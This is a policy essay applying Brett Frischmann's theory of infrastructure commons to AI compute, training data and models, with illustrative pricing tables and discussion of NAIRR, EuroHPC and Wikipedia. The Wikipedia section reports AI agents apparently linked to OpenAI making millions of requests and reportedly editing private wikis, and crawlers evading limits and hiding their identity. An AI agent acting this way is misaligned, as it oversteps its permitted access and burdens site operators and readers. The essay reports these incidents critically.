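# Brett Frischmann's theory of infrastructure commons, applied to AI compute, data and models

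## Frischmann's theory of infrastructure and shared access

Developers of modern AI systems depend on compute, training data and foundation models. Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. Training data is the text, images and other material that a model learns from. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Companies own much of all three, and the owners decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Some scholars and campaigners think the owners should not make those decisions alone, and they often support this view by calling the resources infrastructure.

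Roads, telephone lines and postal services are open to everyone on roughly equal terms, so calling a resource infrastructure suggests that its owner should run it the same way. Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, developed an economic theory for this idea in an article, *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management* (2005), and a book, *Infrastructure* (2012). His main examples were roads, lakes, basic research and the Internet. Later writers did most of the work of applying the theory to AI, and how well it applies depends on details that the word "infrastructure" does not convey.

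Advocates of open networks had relied on analogies with highways for years before Frischmann's article. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor and one of those advocates, conceded in a reply to the article that the analogies had not been enough. Economists had the simple idea that markets should be left alone unless there was a strong reason to intervene, and Lessig thought that advocates of open networks had only "powerful intuitions" to set against it.

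### What counts as infrastructure

Economists who study roads or power grids mostly ask about supply. Can the owner keep out people who do not pay? Is there room for more than one provider? Will a dominant firm abuse its position? Frischmann thinks these questions matter but cover only half the subject, because they pass over what people do with the resource once they have it. His definition starts from use. A resource is infrastructure if it meets all of these conditions:

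1. Many people can use it at the same time, at least up to some level of demand.
2. People want it mainly as an input, for the sake of what they can make or do with it.
3. It can go into a wide range of goods and services, which may include private, public and social goods.

This is roughly the 2012 book's account, as Frischmann restates it in *On the Infrastructural Nature of NPUs*, a comment on the legal casebook *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*.

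Sharable resources are either nonrival or partially nonrival. An idea is nonrival because one more person can use it without leaving less for others. A road is partially nonrival because drivers can share it without loss until it fills up, and then they slow one another down. How to ration a full road is a separate problem, and a large one for compute. An apple is neither, since eating it uses it up.

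The condition about inputs is that a resource's value comes mainly from what people use it to do. Frischmann grants that driving can be a pleasure in itself, but most of a road's value lies in the trade, work and visits it makes possible. People want the road because they want what they can do with it, which economists call derived demand.

The requirement that a resource support a range of outputs excludes many resources. An electricity grid meets it because the grid powers toasters and computers alike, and its operator designs it for neither. A road that leads only to a few private factories does not meet it, even though the road is sharable and an input. Each factory owner can work out what the road is worth to the business and pay accordingly. *Commons and Growth* (2013), a long review by the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, takes the road example from the 2012 book.

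A resource's type also depends on what people make with it. Commercial infrastructure is an input to private goods, which one person's use takes away from others. Public infrastructure is an input to public goods, which many people can enjoy at once, as passers-by enjoy the sight of a flower garden. Social infrastructure is an input to social goods (called nonmarket goods in the 2005 article), the valued outcomes that markets do not price, such as civic participation. The difference between public and social goods is somewhat unclear. A passer-by has to look at the garden to benefit from it, whereas a citizen who never goes online may still benefit from other people's careful online debate about a proposed law. Both kinds of good can produce spillovers, benefits to third parties for which nobody pays the resource's user or owner.

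Frischmann lists cable television as commercial infrastructure, basic research as public and lakes as social. Many resources belong to more than one type. He lists roads as both commercial and social, and the Internet as all three. Firms sell films and software over the Internet, people publish material on it that anyone may read and reuse, and families, communities and political debates depend on it.

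The argument for open access depends on the type of infrastructure. When users make private goods, their customers pay for the benefits, so the users can pay what access is worth. Frischmann thinks competition law is then enough to decide whether an owner must provide access. With public and social infrastructure, the market can fail even if it is competitive. His theory therefore differs from most public utility regulation, which imposes duties such as equal access and fair prices on providers of essential services. Lawyers usually defend those duties on the grounds of the provider's market power. The casebook mostly does the same, and Frischmann complains that it treats spillovers as an exception when in his view they are the normal case. So a finding that some market in AI resources has many competitors would not, by itself, refute his argument.

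### Why owners serve the wrong users

Users will pay for access only up to what they expect to gain themselves. If their use has large spillovers, their bids understate its value to society, and the owner sees only the bids. Frischmann takes an example from the legal scholar Arti Rai. Malaria was killing more than a million people a year, so a vaccine would have had enormous social value, but most of its buyers would have been in poor countries. Research towards one therefore had little commercial value, and a laboratory doing it could not have offered much for access to a patented technique.

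Suppose, for example, that serving one more user costs the owner nothing and that three users want access. An advertiser would pay 100 and create social value of 100, including its own gain. A start-up would pay 40 and create 60. A public health team would pay 20 and create 150.

| What the owner charges | Who gets access | Revenue | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to everyone | Advertiser | 100 | 100 |
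| 40 to everyone | Advertiser and start-up | 80 | 160 |
| 20 to everyone | All three | 60 | 310 |
| Each user's maximum | All three | 160 | 310 |

An owner who has to charge a single price earns most by charging 100, which only the advertiser would pay, and the resulting social value is 100. At a price of 20, all three users would get access and the social value would be 310. The public health team would pay the least of the three but create the most value. Frischmann proposes ranking users by both measures as a thought experiment. He expects the two rankings to match, or nearly so, for commercial infrastructure and to differ widely for the other types.

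Whether a price of 20 is enough depends on the fixed cost of building the resource. That price raises 60, which covers a cost of 50 but falls 60 short of a cost of 120. No single price would cover 120, since the most that any of them raises is 100, yet a resource that yields 310 is worth building for 120. The argument from demand gives a reason to want wide access, but it doesn't settle who should pay the missing 60.

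Owners also decide what to build, and this seems to trouble Frischmann at least as much as price. An owner who earns money from advertisers will add what advertisers want, and after some years the resource may suit little else. His main example in 2005 was the Internet. Under its end-to-end design, network operators passed data along without distinguishing between senders or purposes, so they could not tailor the network to the most lucrative traffic. Critics pointed out that this was hardly neutral, because it put telephone calls and video, which suffer from delays, at a disadvantage compared with email. Frischmann accepted that this was a real drawback, but he feared that if operators could sort traffic, they would introduce a worse bias in favour of whatever earned them money.

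Owners sometimes open a network of their own accord, because it is worth more to its users as more people join. A telephone subscriber will pay more for a network that reaches more people, so the company profits from growth. But the people who gain from a better-informed electorate may not subscribe to anything, and no subscription price captures what they gain. Frischmann separates these two effects because owners can turn a good part of the benefit to subscribers into revenue, but have much less chance of doing so with the benefit to the wider public.

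In the bottom row of the table, the owner charges each user the most it would pay, serves all three and raises 160, enough to cover even the fixed cost of 120. Economists call this perfect price discrimination. Frischmann agrees that it could remove some of his concerns and that the extra revenue might encourage investment. He still distrusts it, because the owner must know the most that every user would pay, which is rarely possible, and the effects of doing it imperfectly can be good or bad. For example, if the owner overestimates what the public health team would pay and asks for 30, the team goes without access and society loses 150 in value.

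Even perfect knowledge would not help the owner allocate the resource well if capacity ran short. If the resource could serve only two users, the owner would turn away the public health team, whose bid is the smallest. The remaining two would create 160 in value, whereas turning away the start-up would have left 250. The owner can also never collect more than 160 from these users, so it would not build a resource that cost 200, even though the resource would create 310 in value.

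Owners who profit from charging different users different prices will invest in ways to tell them apart. Frischmann expects this to shift the technology, and even the regulations, towards commercial uses. He has since added that an owner who can see what users are doing gains power over them, a concern that applies most directly to foundation models.

### Shared access and who owns the resource

Frischmann's alternative is commons management, which means sharing a resource within a community on terms that do not depend on who uses it or for what. Access can be free or paid, and the resource can be publicly or privately owned. For example, drivers pay tolls on some highways, and people buy stamps to send letters. Commons management is also compatible with regulation. The law strictly controls hazardous cargo on highways that are otherwise open to everyone.

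Frischmann does not want to open all infrastructure. He comes close to that position in the introduction to his 2005 article, where he promises strong economic arguments for open access to any resource that meets his criteria, but he later says that the arguments vary in strength from one class of resource to another. Benkler reports that in the book he explicitly rejects the formula "if infrastructure, then commons". For resources that are not purely commercial, the book's case for open access rests largely on uncertainty about the social value of future uses. If a government knew that a public health team was the user that mattered, it could pay for the team's access. That becomes hard when there are thousands of small users and no way to tell which of them will turn out to be important. Applying the same access rule to everyone is crude, but it means that neither the owner nor the government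 has to choose which users to favor.

Who owns a resource is a separate question from who may use it. Travelers want a road just as much whether a company or a county owns it. Private corporations owned most of the older transport and communication networks in the United States and still had to serve the public without discrimination. Ownership does affect how the money is raised and what happens when the resource gets crowded, but Frischmann treats it as a question about how to meet demand, to be settled after the demand is understood. His article describes many arrangements that produce shared access, three of which are especially relevant to AI.

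Public provision is one way to support shared access. The US federal government funded half of the country's basic research in 1999, and when the results of such funding go straight into the public domain, nobody has to recover the cost from users. But public money does not guarantee openness. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 encouraged researchers with federal grants to patent their inventions, and in Frischmann's account it replaced government control over access with private control.

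Another way to secure shared access is to impose access duties on private owners. Common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, must take all customers on nondiscriminatory terms. In competition law, the essential facilities doctrine can require a firm to share an input that its rivals cannot do without. The owner keeps the resource and may charge for it, but has less freedom to choose who uses it. Frischmann argues that spillovers can strengthen the case for common carriage, beyond the usual concern for competition.

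The remaining route is open release, in which whoever controls a resource lets anyone use it, by licence or by custom. Much depends on how firmly the release binds the owner. Frischmann counts some private firms that choose to treat all customers alike as practising commons management, and Benkler objects that this threatens to make the term meaningless. A firm that offers everyone the same price but can change its mind is exercising its property rights. To create a commons, it has to give up the right to discriminate, as firms do when they publish software under a free software licence. The Internet's history gives the objection some support. Network operators followed the end-to-end principle voluntarily, but some later found ways around it, which started the fight over network neutrality rules. Supporters of those rules wanted to impose access duties because custom was no longer enough.

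### Funding, politics and evidence

In a 2012 online symposium, summarised in the Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2012), the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that Frischmann's book says too little about how infrastructure is funded and almost nothing about how politics distorts it. Public choice theory, the economic study of political behaviour, predicts that large public projects will run into trouble because legislators trade votes for one another's schemes, firms lobby for favours, and regulators come to serve the companies they regulate. According to Thierer, the book deals with the last of these problems in a single footnote and attributes general claims about government failure to "ideological and perhaps cultural beliefs". Thierer responds that decades of research have documented such failures.

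The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Commentary on Infrastructure* lists two posts that Frischmann contributed to the same symposium. The title of one describes the step from infrastructure to commons as "An Analytical Framework, Not a Rule", and the other is called *Recognizing the Limits of Models and Empirics*. Neither title suggests that he thinks his theory settles what governments should build. He answers the worry about politics more directly in his comment on the casebook, where he argues that commons management protects a resource from government as well as from the market, because a rule of equal treatment gives firms less to gain by lobbying for special access.

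That seems right but incomplete. An official who cannot favour one user over another has less to offer a lobbyist. But in the invented example, somebody still has to supply the missing 60, and somebody has to decide how large the resource should be and what counts as a fair price. Lobbyists can try to influence all of those decisions. The dismissive line that Thierer quotes also seems inconsistent with the 2005 article, in which Frischmann takes government failure quite seriously when arguing against subsidies for selected users.

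Benkler is much more sympathetic, but he finds the same gap. Frischmann opens the book by lamenting the decay of American infrastructure, yet Benkler observes that he never answers whether the United States should copy Australia's public investment in fibre networks. Benkler also thinks the theory covers too many different things, since ideas never run out, while roads get crowded and fish stocks collapse. Open access to the world's fisheries was a disaster, so if the environment counts as infrastructure, the word "commons" has to be stretched to include arrangements such as quotas and permits, which Benkler considers a loss.

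Benkler's own case for commons rests on uncertainty. When nobody knows which ideas will work, letting people try things without first negotiating with an owner is valuable. Benkler acknowledges that commons can become congested in some cases and, more generally, lack a simple way to collect payment. His argument is more practical than Frischmann's in one respect, because it depends on evidence that the future is hard to predict, which is easier to find than an estimate of spillovers.

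Estimates of that kind are the theory's weak point. Frischmann acknowledged in a footnote to the 2005 article that his claim about large and underappreciated social gains is a very strong one that needs empirical support. Economists had tried to measure what highways contribute, but they generally looked at economic growth or industrial productivity, which miss much of what he had in mind. If the invented example had no spillovers, so that each user created only as much value as it would pay, cutting the price from 100 to 20 would still raise social value from 100 to 160. Any economist would expect that gain from lowering a monopoly price. The other 150 comes entirely from spillovers, whose size is assumed in the example and would be very hard to measure in a real resource.

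## Computing power as shared infrastructure

Computing power easily passes two of Frischmann's tests, because people want it as an input and use it to make a very wide range of things. *NAIRR at 2 years*, a progress report by the US National Science Foundation, describes how three teams have used the US government's shared research computers: one trained a model to recognise crop pests, another worked on planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer, and a third tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. Advertisers and film studios use much the same chips.

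Compute is less clearly sharable. Frischmann counts computer networks among his partially nonrival resources, and a cluster of AI chips is similar. Many people can use it at once, and its operator can divide a single chip between users. While some chips are idle, another user can join without reducing the chip time available to the others, but once every chip is busy, giving time to one user leaves less for everyone else.

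Roads work the same way at rush hour, but most of them empty at night. Demand for compute may never fall like that, because a developer training a large model can use almost any number of chips that become available. Frischmann concedes that most economists would call even uncongested use of such a resource rival, since it takes up part of a fixed capacity. Their description seems more accurate for a busy cluster. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a survey of collective ways to govern AI resources, describes the compute behind the most advanced models as "highly rival". Compute is therefore at best partially nonrival, and anyone who wants to share it needs a way to ration it.

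### Who gets the chips when there are too few

Frischmann considers several responses to congestion. The owner can add capacity, charge for access or restrict some kinds of use. Users can also queue, which Benkler thinks makes sense when waiting costs less than adding capacity or running a pricing system. To illustrate a restriction, Frischmann imagines keeping large trucks off a highway at rush hour. If that frees enough room, everyone else can drive without delay, and the trucking firms bear the cost.

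These responses give different results for the three users in the earlier example. The advertiser would pay 100 for access and create social value of 100, the start-up would pay 40 and create 60, and the public health team would pay 20 and create 150. Suppose that each needs 100 chip-hours and that only 200 exist.

| Rule | Who gets the chips | Social value |
|---|---|---|
| Sell to the highest bidders | Advertiser and start-up | 160 |
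| Draw two users at random | Any two | About 207 on average |
| Exclude advertising | Start-up and public health team | 210 |
| Pick the most valuable pair | Advertiser and public health team | 250 |
| Add 100 chip-hours | All three | 310 |

A queue gives the same average as a random draw if the order of arrival is unrelated to value. Dividing the hours equally would also yield about 207 if completing two-thirds of a job gave two-thirds of its value. But many computing jobs are worth little until they are finished.

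The cluster can serve only two of the three users, so declaring it open to all of them does not settle which two to serve. Commons management was appealing largely because nobody had to judge the users. Here, choosing without judging them yields 43 less on average than the best choice, and serving the highest bidders yields 90 less.

The rule about trucks depends on how much road a vehicle takes up, regardless of what it is carrying. The equivalent for compute would be a limit on the size of jobs at busy times, but this would not solve the problem because all three users want the same number of hours. To favour the public health team, somebody has to consider what each job is for.

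Adding capacity avoids the choice, but the example shows why private owners may add too little. If the first 200 chip-hours go to the highest bidders, another 100 would raise social value by 150 but bring in at most 20 in extra revenue. A company would add them only if they cost less than 20. This is the strongest argument for public spending on compute, but it depends on how well the existing chips are rationed. If the advertiser and the public health team already have the first 200 hours, the extra 100 go to the start-up and add only 60.

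### The National AI Research Resource

The US government's main scheme for sharing compute is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. A federal task force had recommended that Congress commit $2.6 billion, but the American Institute of Physics reported that the pilot began with existing agency resources and in-kind contributions from companies. In September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting programme.

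The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), a statement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will lead the new operation and receive $35 million over five years. That money pays for coordination and support and cannot be spent on new machines, according to GrantExec's grants listing, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that NSF has a separate $100 million programme for regional hubs, starting with ten.

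NAIRR's allocation rules show what sharing a scarce resource involves in practice. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, January 2026) sets them out for applicants. A project must have an AI component, and its members must work through an eligible organisation in the United States and openly publish what they produce. Applicants send a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers assess how well it fits the programme's focus areas, whether the team is ready and competent, and whether the project needs the resources requested. A committee then matches successful projects to machines and may give them less than they requested. Applicants hear back within three months, and successful ones have a year to use their allocation.

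The scheme is only partly commons management in Frischmann's sense, because it is fairly neutral about who the users are but not about what they want to do. It promises equal access whatever an institution's size, funding or field, but reviewers compare each project with a list of favoured purposes. The duty to publish also tends to select users whose work benefits other people, without anyone having to estimate how large the benefit is. An advertiser would probably refuse that duty, while a public health team would probably have published anyway.

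Companies supply a good part of the resource. In April 2025 Katie Antypas, who directed the NSF office responsible for research computing, counted 26 companies and nonprofit organisations that contributed in kind. She reported in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) that government agencies were supporting 266 projects and industry 172, with some counted in both groups. She thought the partnership gave researchers far more than a purely public scheme could.

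It also gives the companies a role in allocation, because each has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from the companies. By January 2026, the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google were listed as "On Pause". Benkler's objection to voluntary sharing applies here, since a provider that can stop whenever it likes keeps control.

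The public part of the pool is small. NAIRR's January 2026 list includes 1,360 NVIDIA chips of the H100 generation, which developers use to train and run large models, spread over five university-based systems. NSF has also paid for 272 chips of that generation for NAIRR projects at the University of Illinois, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*. Even if none of those are on the list, the total would be about 1,630. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 analysis from Georgetown University, gave a higher estimate that included older machines. It put the whole pool at the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100s if every machine ran at full capacity. That was probably too high, since CSET noted that the pilot could allocate only part of two of the systems. Meta alone announced in early 2024 that it aimed to have about 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. The 1,360 chips on NAIRR's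 list are about 0.4 per cent of that number.

Money is part of the reason. Public buyers used to have a specialist market largely to themselves. The Texas Advanced Computing Center is building the largest academic supercomputing facility in the United States, with total funding of about $457 million. Its director, Dan Stanzione, told the student newspaper The Daily Texan that the cost of parts had become a challenge because the centre now competes for them with companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars (*NSF awards university nearly half million dollars to contribute to supercomputer project*, 2026).

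### Europe's AI Factories and gigafactories

The European Union owns more of its shared capacity. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, runs a network of AI Factories that open these machines to start-ups and small companies as well as researchers. One of the machines, JUPITER in Germany, ranked among the world's ten most powerful in November 2026, and a second machine of its class should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The ranking somewhat overstates the relative power of public machines, because it covers only computers whose owners submit results, which leaves out many of the largest private AI clusters.

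The planned gigafactories would be much larger. In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven of them, at a total cost of about €30 billion. It hopes to raise over €10 billion from public budgets, including those of member states, and €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that only about €1 billion had been committed when the call opened, and that the chips would still be American.

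Relying on private money may limit who can use the gigafactories. Frischmann warned in 2005 that investors who pay to expand a resource may push for control over who uses it, so that they can collect payment. The EU hopes for two private euros for every public one, and the investors will want a return. If they earn it by selling most of the chip-hours to the highest bidders, the gigafactories will add a lot of European capacity but little shared infrastructure. Public funders can prevent this by reserving a share of the hours in advance, but that makes the investment less attractive.

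### The case for public AI

Some campaigners want to go further and make public provision the normal way to supply AI. In its white paper *Public AI*, the coalition Public AI Network (2024) calls for public investment in compute, data and models. It compares AI with railways, electricity and broadcasting, and describes infrastructure as "shared means to many ends". A footnote credits the paper's use of the word "infrastructure" to Frischmann's book and to work by the information scholar Geoffrey Bowker and colleagues.

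However, the paper's definition is looser than Frischmann's, covering shared resources that support economic and social wellbeing. Frischmann also asks whether people value a resource mainly as an input and whether one person's use limits another's. The second question is the difficult one for compute. The coalition goes beyond Frischmann on ownership, which he keeps separate from access. It wants ultimate public control and universal access, either free or at cost.

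Much of the paper's argument is about market power. The coalition expects a few companies to lock in their customers and then raise prices or let quality slip, as it thinks social media and app stores have done. A public provider would give customers an alternative, and public compute clusters could save start-ups millions of dollars. These arguments are reasonable, but they come from public utility and competition law and would hold even if AI had no spillovers. Universal access at cost also doesn't settle who goes without when chips are scarce. In the example, if 100 chip-hours cost 30 to supply, a price of 30 would shut out the public health team.

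Garrido-Merchán proposes a different model, based on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Ostrom found that communities often managed scarce resources well for generations when they clearly defined who was a member, monitored use and let most users help change the rules. This kind of commons is designed for rivalrous resources, so it suits compute better than the model of an open road does. NAIRR has some of its features, such as defined eligibility and required reports. Its new operations centre will also set up a user forum, but the forum will give advice, not make rules.

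### Whether AI chips will leave lasting benefits

Spending on AI chips could still benefit the public if the chips' owners cannot keep most of the value they create. Railways worked this way, according to Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, he compares AI with the booms in railways, electricity and fibre-optic cable. In all three, investors lost fortunes and ownership became concentrated, yet society gained. Track from the 1880s was still in use in the 1920s, power plants from the 1920s and 1930s ran for forty or fifty years, and much of the fibre from the 1990s still carries traffic.

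The owners of these networks could not capture most of the gains. Railways charged farmers by weight and distance, so an Iowa farmer who specialised because Chicago was now within reach kept most of the benefit. The railways could not see which farms were most profitable, and they would have found it hard to go into farming themselves. Kshirsagar finds similar limits on electricity and telephone companies.

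He doubts that AI will follow the pattern. He puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, because heavy use wears chips out and better ones soon replace them. So after a crash, new firms could not build on cheap second-hand chips as Internet companies built on cheap fibre. He also thinks hyperscalers can capture more of their customers' gains, because they charge for use without a legal cap, can see which applications are succeeding, and already sell competing software.

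The second half of this argument applies much better to models than to chips. Kshirsagar notes that Netflix ran its own code on the servers it rented from Amazon, whereas a company that builds on a hyperscaler's model relies on the hyperscaler for the thinking as well as the servers. But a laboratory that rents chips to train its own model is in much the same position as Netflix. For compute alone, the argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that chips age quickly.

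That claim seems too strong. In January 2026 NAIRR was still offering researchers 472 NVIDIA V100 chips, a 2017 design, and several hundred A100s, a 2020 design. Old chips evidently remain useful for teaching and a good deal of research. Researchers pay nothing for them, though, so their use does not show that anyone would buy them. Rental or resale prices for three-year-old chips would be a better test, but Kshirsagar's essay gives none. He may well be right that old chips cannot support a serious rival to Microsoft or Google, but a public health team does not need to compete with those companies and may create large spillovers with hardware that a hyperscaler would discard.

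Law also played a large part in the railway story. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but according to Kshirsagar, its limits on railways took nearly two decades to become effective. If farmers kept their gains partly because regulators held freight rates down, then a government that wants AI to benefit more people can influence whether it does.

Kshirsagar sees one source of hope in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Weights do not wear out, so they could survive a crash and support later innovation, as fibre did. He suggests that governments support them with public compute or with rules that make it easier to switch between systems. Running them still requires chips, but older chips may be good enough.

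### The case for relying on private investment

Several older arguments that were not about AI also count against public compute. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1946 that governments should not subsidise utilities to keep their prices low, because subsidised prices do not show what customers want. Frischmann agrees where a resource is purely commercial, and many buyers of compute are ordinary businesses whose customers pay for the benefits. For those buyers, his theory gives governments little reason to intervene beyond competition law.

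Daniel Spulber and Christopher Yoo, two legal scholars whom Frischmann quotes, warned against treating idle capacity as free, because each extra user means the owner has to expand sooner. They accused courts of overlooking this cost and compared them with managers of computer systems who give away what looks like spare capacity. Frischmann correctly answers that expanding early can be worthwhile when a resource has large public benefits, but somebody still has to pay for the expansion.

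Private investment might also end the shortage by itself. If companies build enough chips for the price of 100 chip-hours to fall below 20, all three users in the example get access without a committee. The hundreds of billions that Stanzione mentions make this more plausible than it would be for most infrastructure. But demand may grow as fast as supply and keep the price from falling that far.

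Access duties on the owners of compute look weaker than public provision. A duty to offer everyone the same terms prevents favouritism but does not increase the supply of chips. With 200 chip-hours available and a price of 40 for every 100, the public health team still goes without, even though nobody has discriminated against it. Price caps have another problem if Kshirsagar is even roughly right about how fast chips age. A railway whose rates were too low still had its track for decades, but a cloud company that cannot recover its costs can stop replacing chips, and its capacity would shrink within a few years.

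A government could instead help chosen users buy compute from private clouds. In the example, a grant of slightly more than 20 would let the public health team outbid the start-up, raising social value from 160 to 250 without a public cluster. Frischmann distrusts such subsidies because officials cannot easily tell which users deserve them. That is a good reason to prefer open access for a resource that never runs out, such as basic research, but a much weaker one for compute, because the people who run a crowded public cluster have to make the same judgement, as NAIRR's reviewers do every month.

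The choice between grants and public clusters depends mostly on cost and control. Hyperscalers buy on a scale that no public programme has matched, so a grant may well buy more chip-hours than the same money spent on public machines. A public cluster offers more control, because no company can suspend access to it.

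## Training data as shared infrastructure

Unlike compute, training data can be shared without users competing for it, because each user can have a complete copy. If the advertiser, the start-up and the public health team all want the same dataset, they can all use it and together create social value of 310. Nobody has to queue, outbid the others or persuade a committee. One dataset can also serve a translation tool, a medical model and a search engine. State of Open Data's *Data infrastructure* treats data as infrastructure under Frischmann's definition, not just by analogy. Fia (2021), in *An Alternative to Data Ownership*, takes a similar view of raw non-personal data. Companies often keep this data to themselves, and Fia would open it to many more users.

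A dataset is nonrival, but the servers that store and deliver it and the labour needed to keep producing it are rival. Garrido-Merchán points out that copying a dataset does not diminish it, whereas hosting, curating and documenting it all use up labour and money.

### Wikipedia and the crawlers

Wikipedia is one of the most important open sources of training data. It has more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026). Its sister site Wikimedia Commons holds 144 million images, videos and other files. Volunteers write the articles, and the Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit funded mostly by small donations from readers, runs the servers. A Creative Commons licence lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, as long as they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms.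 Because an advertiser and a hospital get the same terms, and nobody can withdraw the licence later, Wikipedia meets Benkler's requirement that the right to discriminate between users be given up in a commons.

The servers can still run out of capacity. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that the bandwidth used for downloading images and video had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, in this case to collect material for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, because crawlers request pages regardless of popularity, while people mostly read popular ones. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in regional data centres near readers, but a request for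 an obscure page has to travel to a core data centre.

When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan on Wikimedia's site. These viewers doubled network traffic, which filled some connections for about an hour and slowed page loading for some readers. Wikimedia had built its network to absorb such surges, but crawlers were already using some of the spare capacity.

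Limiting the heaviest users suits Wikipedia better than it suited compute. A crawler uses far more capacity than a reader, so the Wikimedia Foundation can slow it down without asking what the data is for. In April 2025 the Foundation updated its rules for bots, which now recommend bulk downloads instead of page-by-page crawling and limit anyone fetching media files to two simultaneous connections and 25 megabits per second.

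Such a limit can also shut people out. HaeB, a member of the team behind Wikipedia's community newspaper, objected that no public bulk download of the Commons files had existed for over a decade, so developers had no considerate way to get them. If the average file were 3 megabytes, copying all 144 million at the permitted speed would take more than four years. HaeB worried more about the "right to fork", which lets anyone unhappy with how the Foundation runs a project copy it and start again elsewhere. Mueller replied that crawlers were also taking material Wikimedia already offered in bulk, probably because their operators wanted one tool that worked on every website. She promised exceptions for users who needed higher limits.

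Rules for crawlers are also hard to enforce. In their slides *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Petrillo and Müller describe crawlers that ignore a site's instructions, get around its limits and hide their identity. They also found that several teams in one company may collect the same data without knowing about each other, when they could have shared one copy.

AI agents now add to the problems caused by crawlers that gather training data. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation said that AI agents it linked to OpenAI had made millions of automated requests. TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* reported that the agents had probably disrupted Wikimedia's servers in May. According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), the Foundation was more cautious, saying that the traffic might have been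 one cause of a partial outage in a single service.

Wikipedia also depends on its readers, some of whom become editors or donors. Huang and Siddarth (2023) warned in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* that people who get answers from a model may never visit the site the information came from, and so may never contribute to it. There is some evidence that visits have fallen. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, describes a University of Washington paper which found that Google's AI-written search summaries had cut visits to Wikipedia from search by about 5 per cent. Google disputes the measure. Even if the figure is right, the loss of editors could be smaller, since people who wanted a single fact were perhaps never likely to edit an article.

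### Charging for delivery

Mueller and colleagues summarize Wikimedia's position as "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not." The Foundation sells faster access through Wikimedia Enterprise, which offers hourly snapshots and a live stream of changes. In November 2025 it publicly urged AI developers to use the paid service and credit Wikipedia's contributors, as PYMNTS's *Wikipedia Urges AI Companies to Stop Website Scraping* reported. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers, alongside Google and several smaller firms. The terms of the paid plans are not public, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*.

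Wikimedia offers a paid service for faster access to its data alongside a free copy. This avoids the risk that Frischmann saw in charging users different prices, because a public health team can use the free copy if the price is too high. Wikimedia doesn't need to know what anyone would pay, because companies that value speed will choose the paid service. The arrangement fails only if the free version becomes too slow or out of date to be a real alternative.

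Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, are more worried that the deals look close to enclosure, the historical fencing off of shared land by landowners, because they think a few large customers could gain influence by threatening to leave. They propose a levy on high-volume AI use, a cap on the share of Wikimedia's budget that may come from any one company, and a say for the community over the terms. They also object that contributors cannot permit public-interest uses while refusing corporate ones. This is an objection to commons management itself, since a licence that let contributors choose would make access depend on the use.

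Their point about money is harder to answer. Free access to OpenSSL, software that secures much of the Internet, had produced enormous benefits but almost no revenue. The project was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when a serious bug was discovered in 2014.

Few sites can bargain as Wikipedia does. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) cites figures from 51Degrees showing that visits from AI bots rose by more than 60 per cent in a year. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes open-source software projects that are struggling under the same load and for which lawsuits are impractical. A small project can block crawlers, but it has little chance of getting Microsoft to pay. If enough sites block them, the supply of open data will shrink even though copying it still costs almost nothing.

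### Data that stays inside companies

A lot of valuable data never reaches the open web. *Data is Infrastructure*, by the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2024), argues that companies rarely trade data as a commodity. They mostly use it internally, to profile users, train models, make predictions and extend products that they sell to advertisers and other customers. In an article for ProMarket, Bietti adds that data gets its value from a particular context and is usually a by-product of a system designed for another purpose.

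If Bietti is right, forcing a company to hand over a copy of its data may achieve little, because the data was useful in combination with the company's software, chips and user interfaces. She therefore finds data ownership, privacy rights and limited sharing duties too narrow, and wants regulation in the public interest that changes how companies produce, store and manage data. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, she calls concentration in AI markets "almost a certainty", given how much data, computing power and storage the models need.

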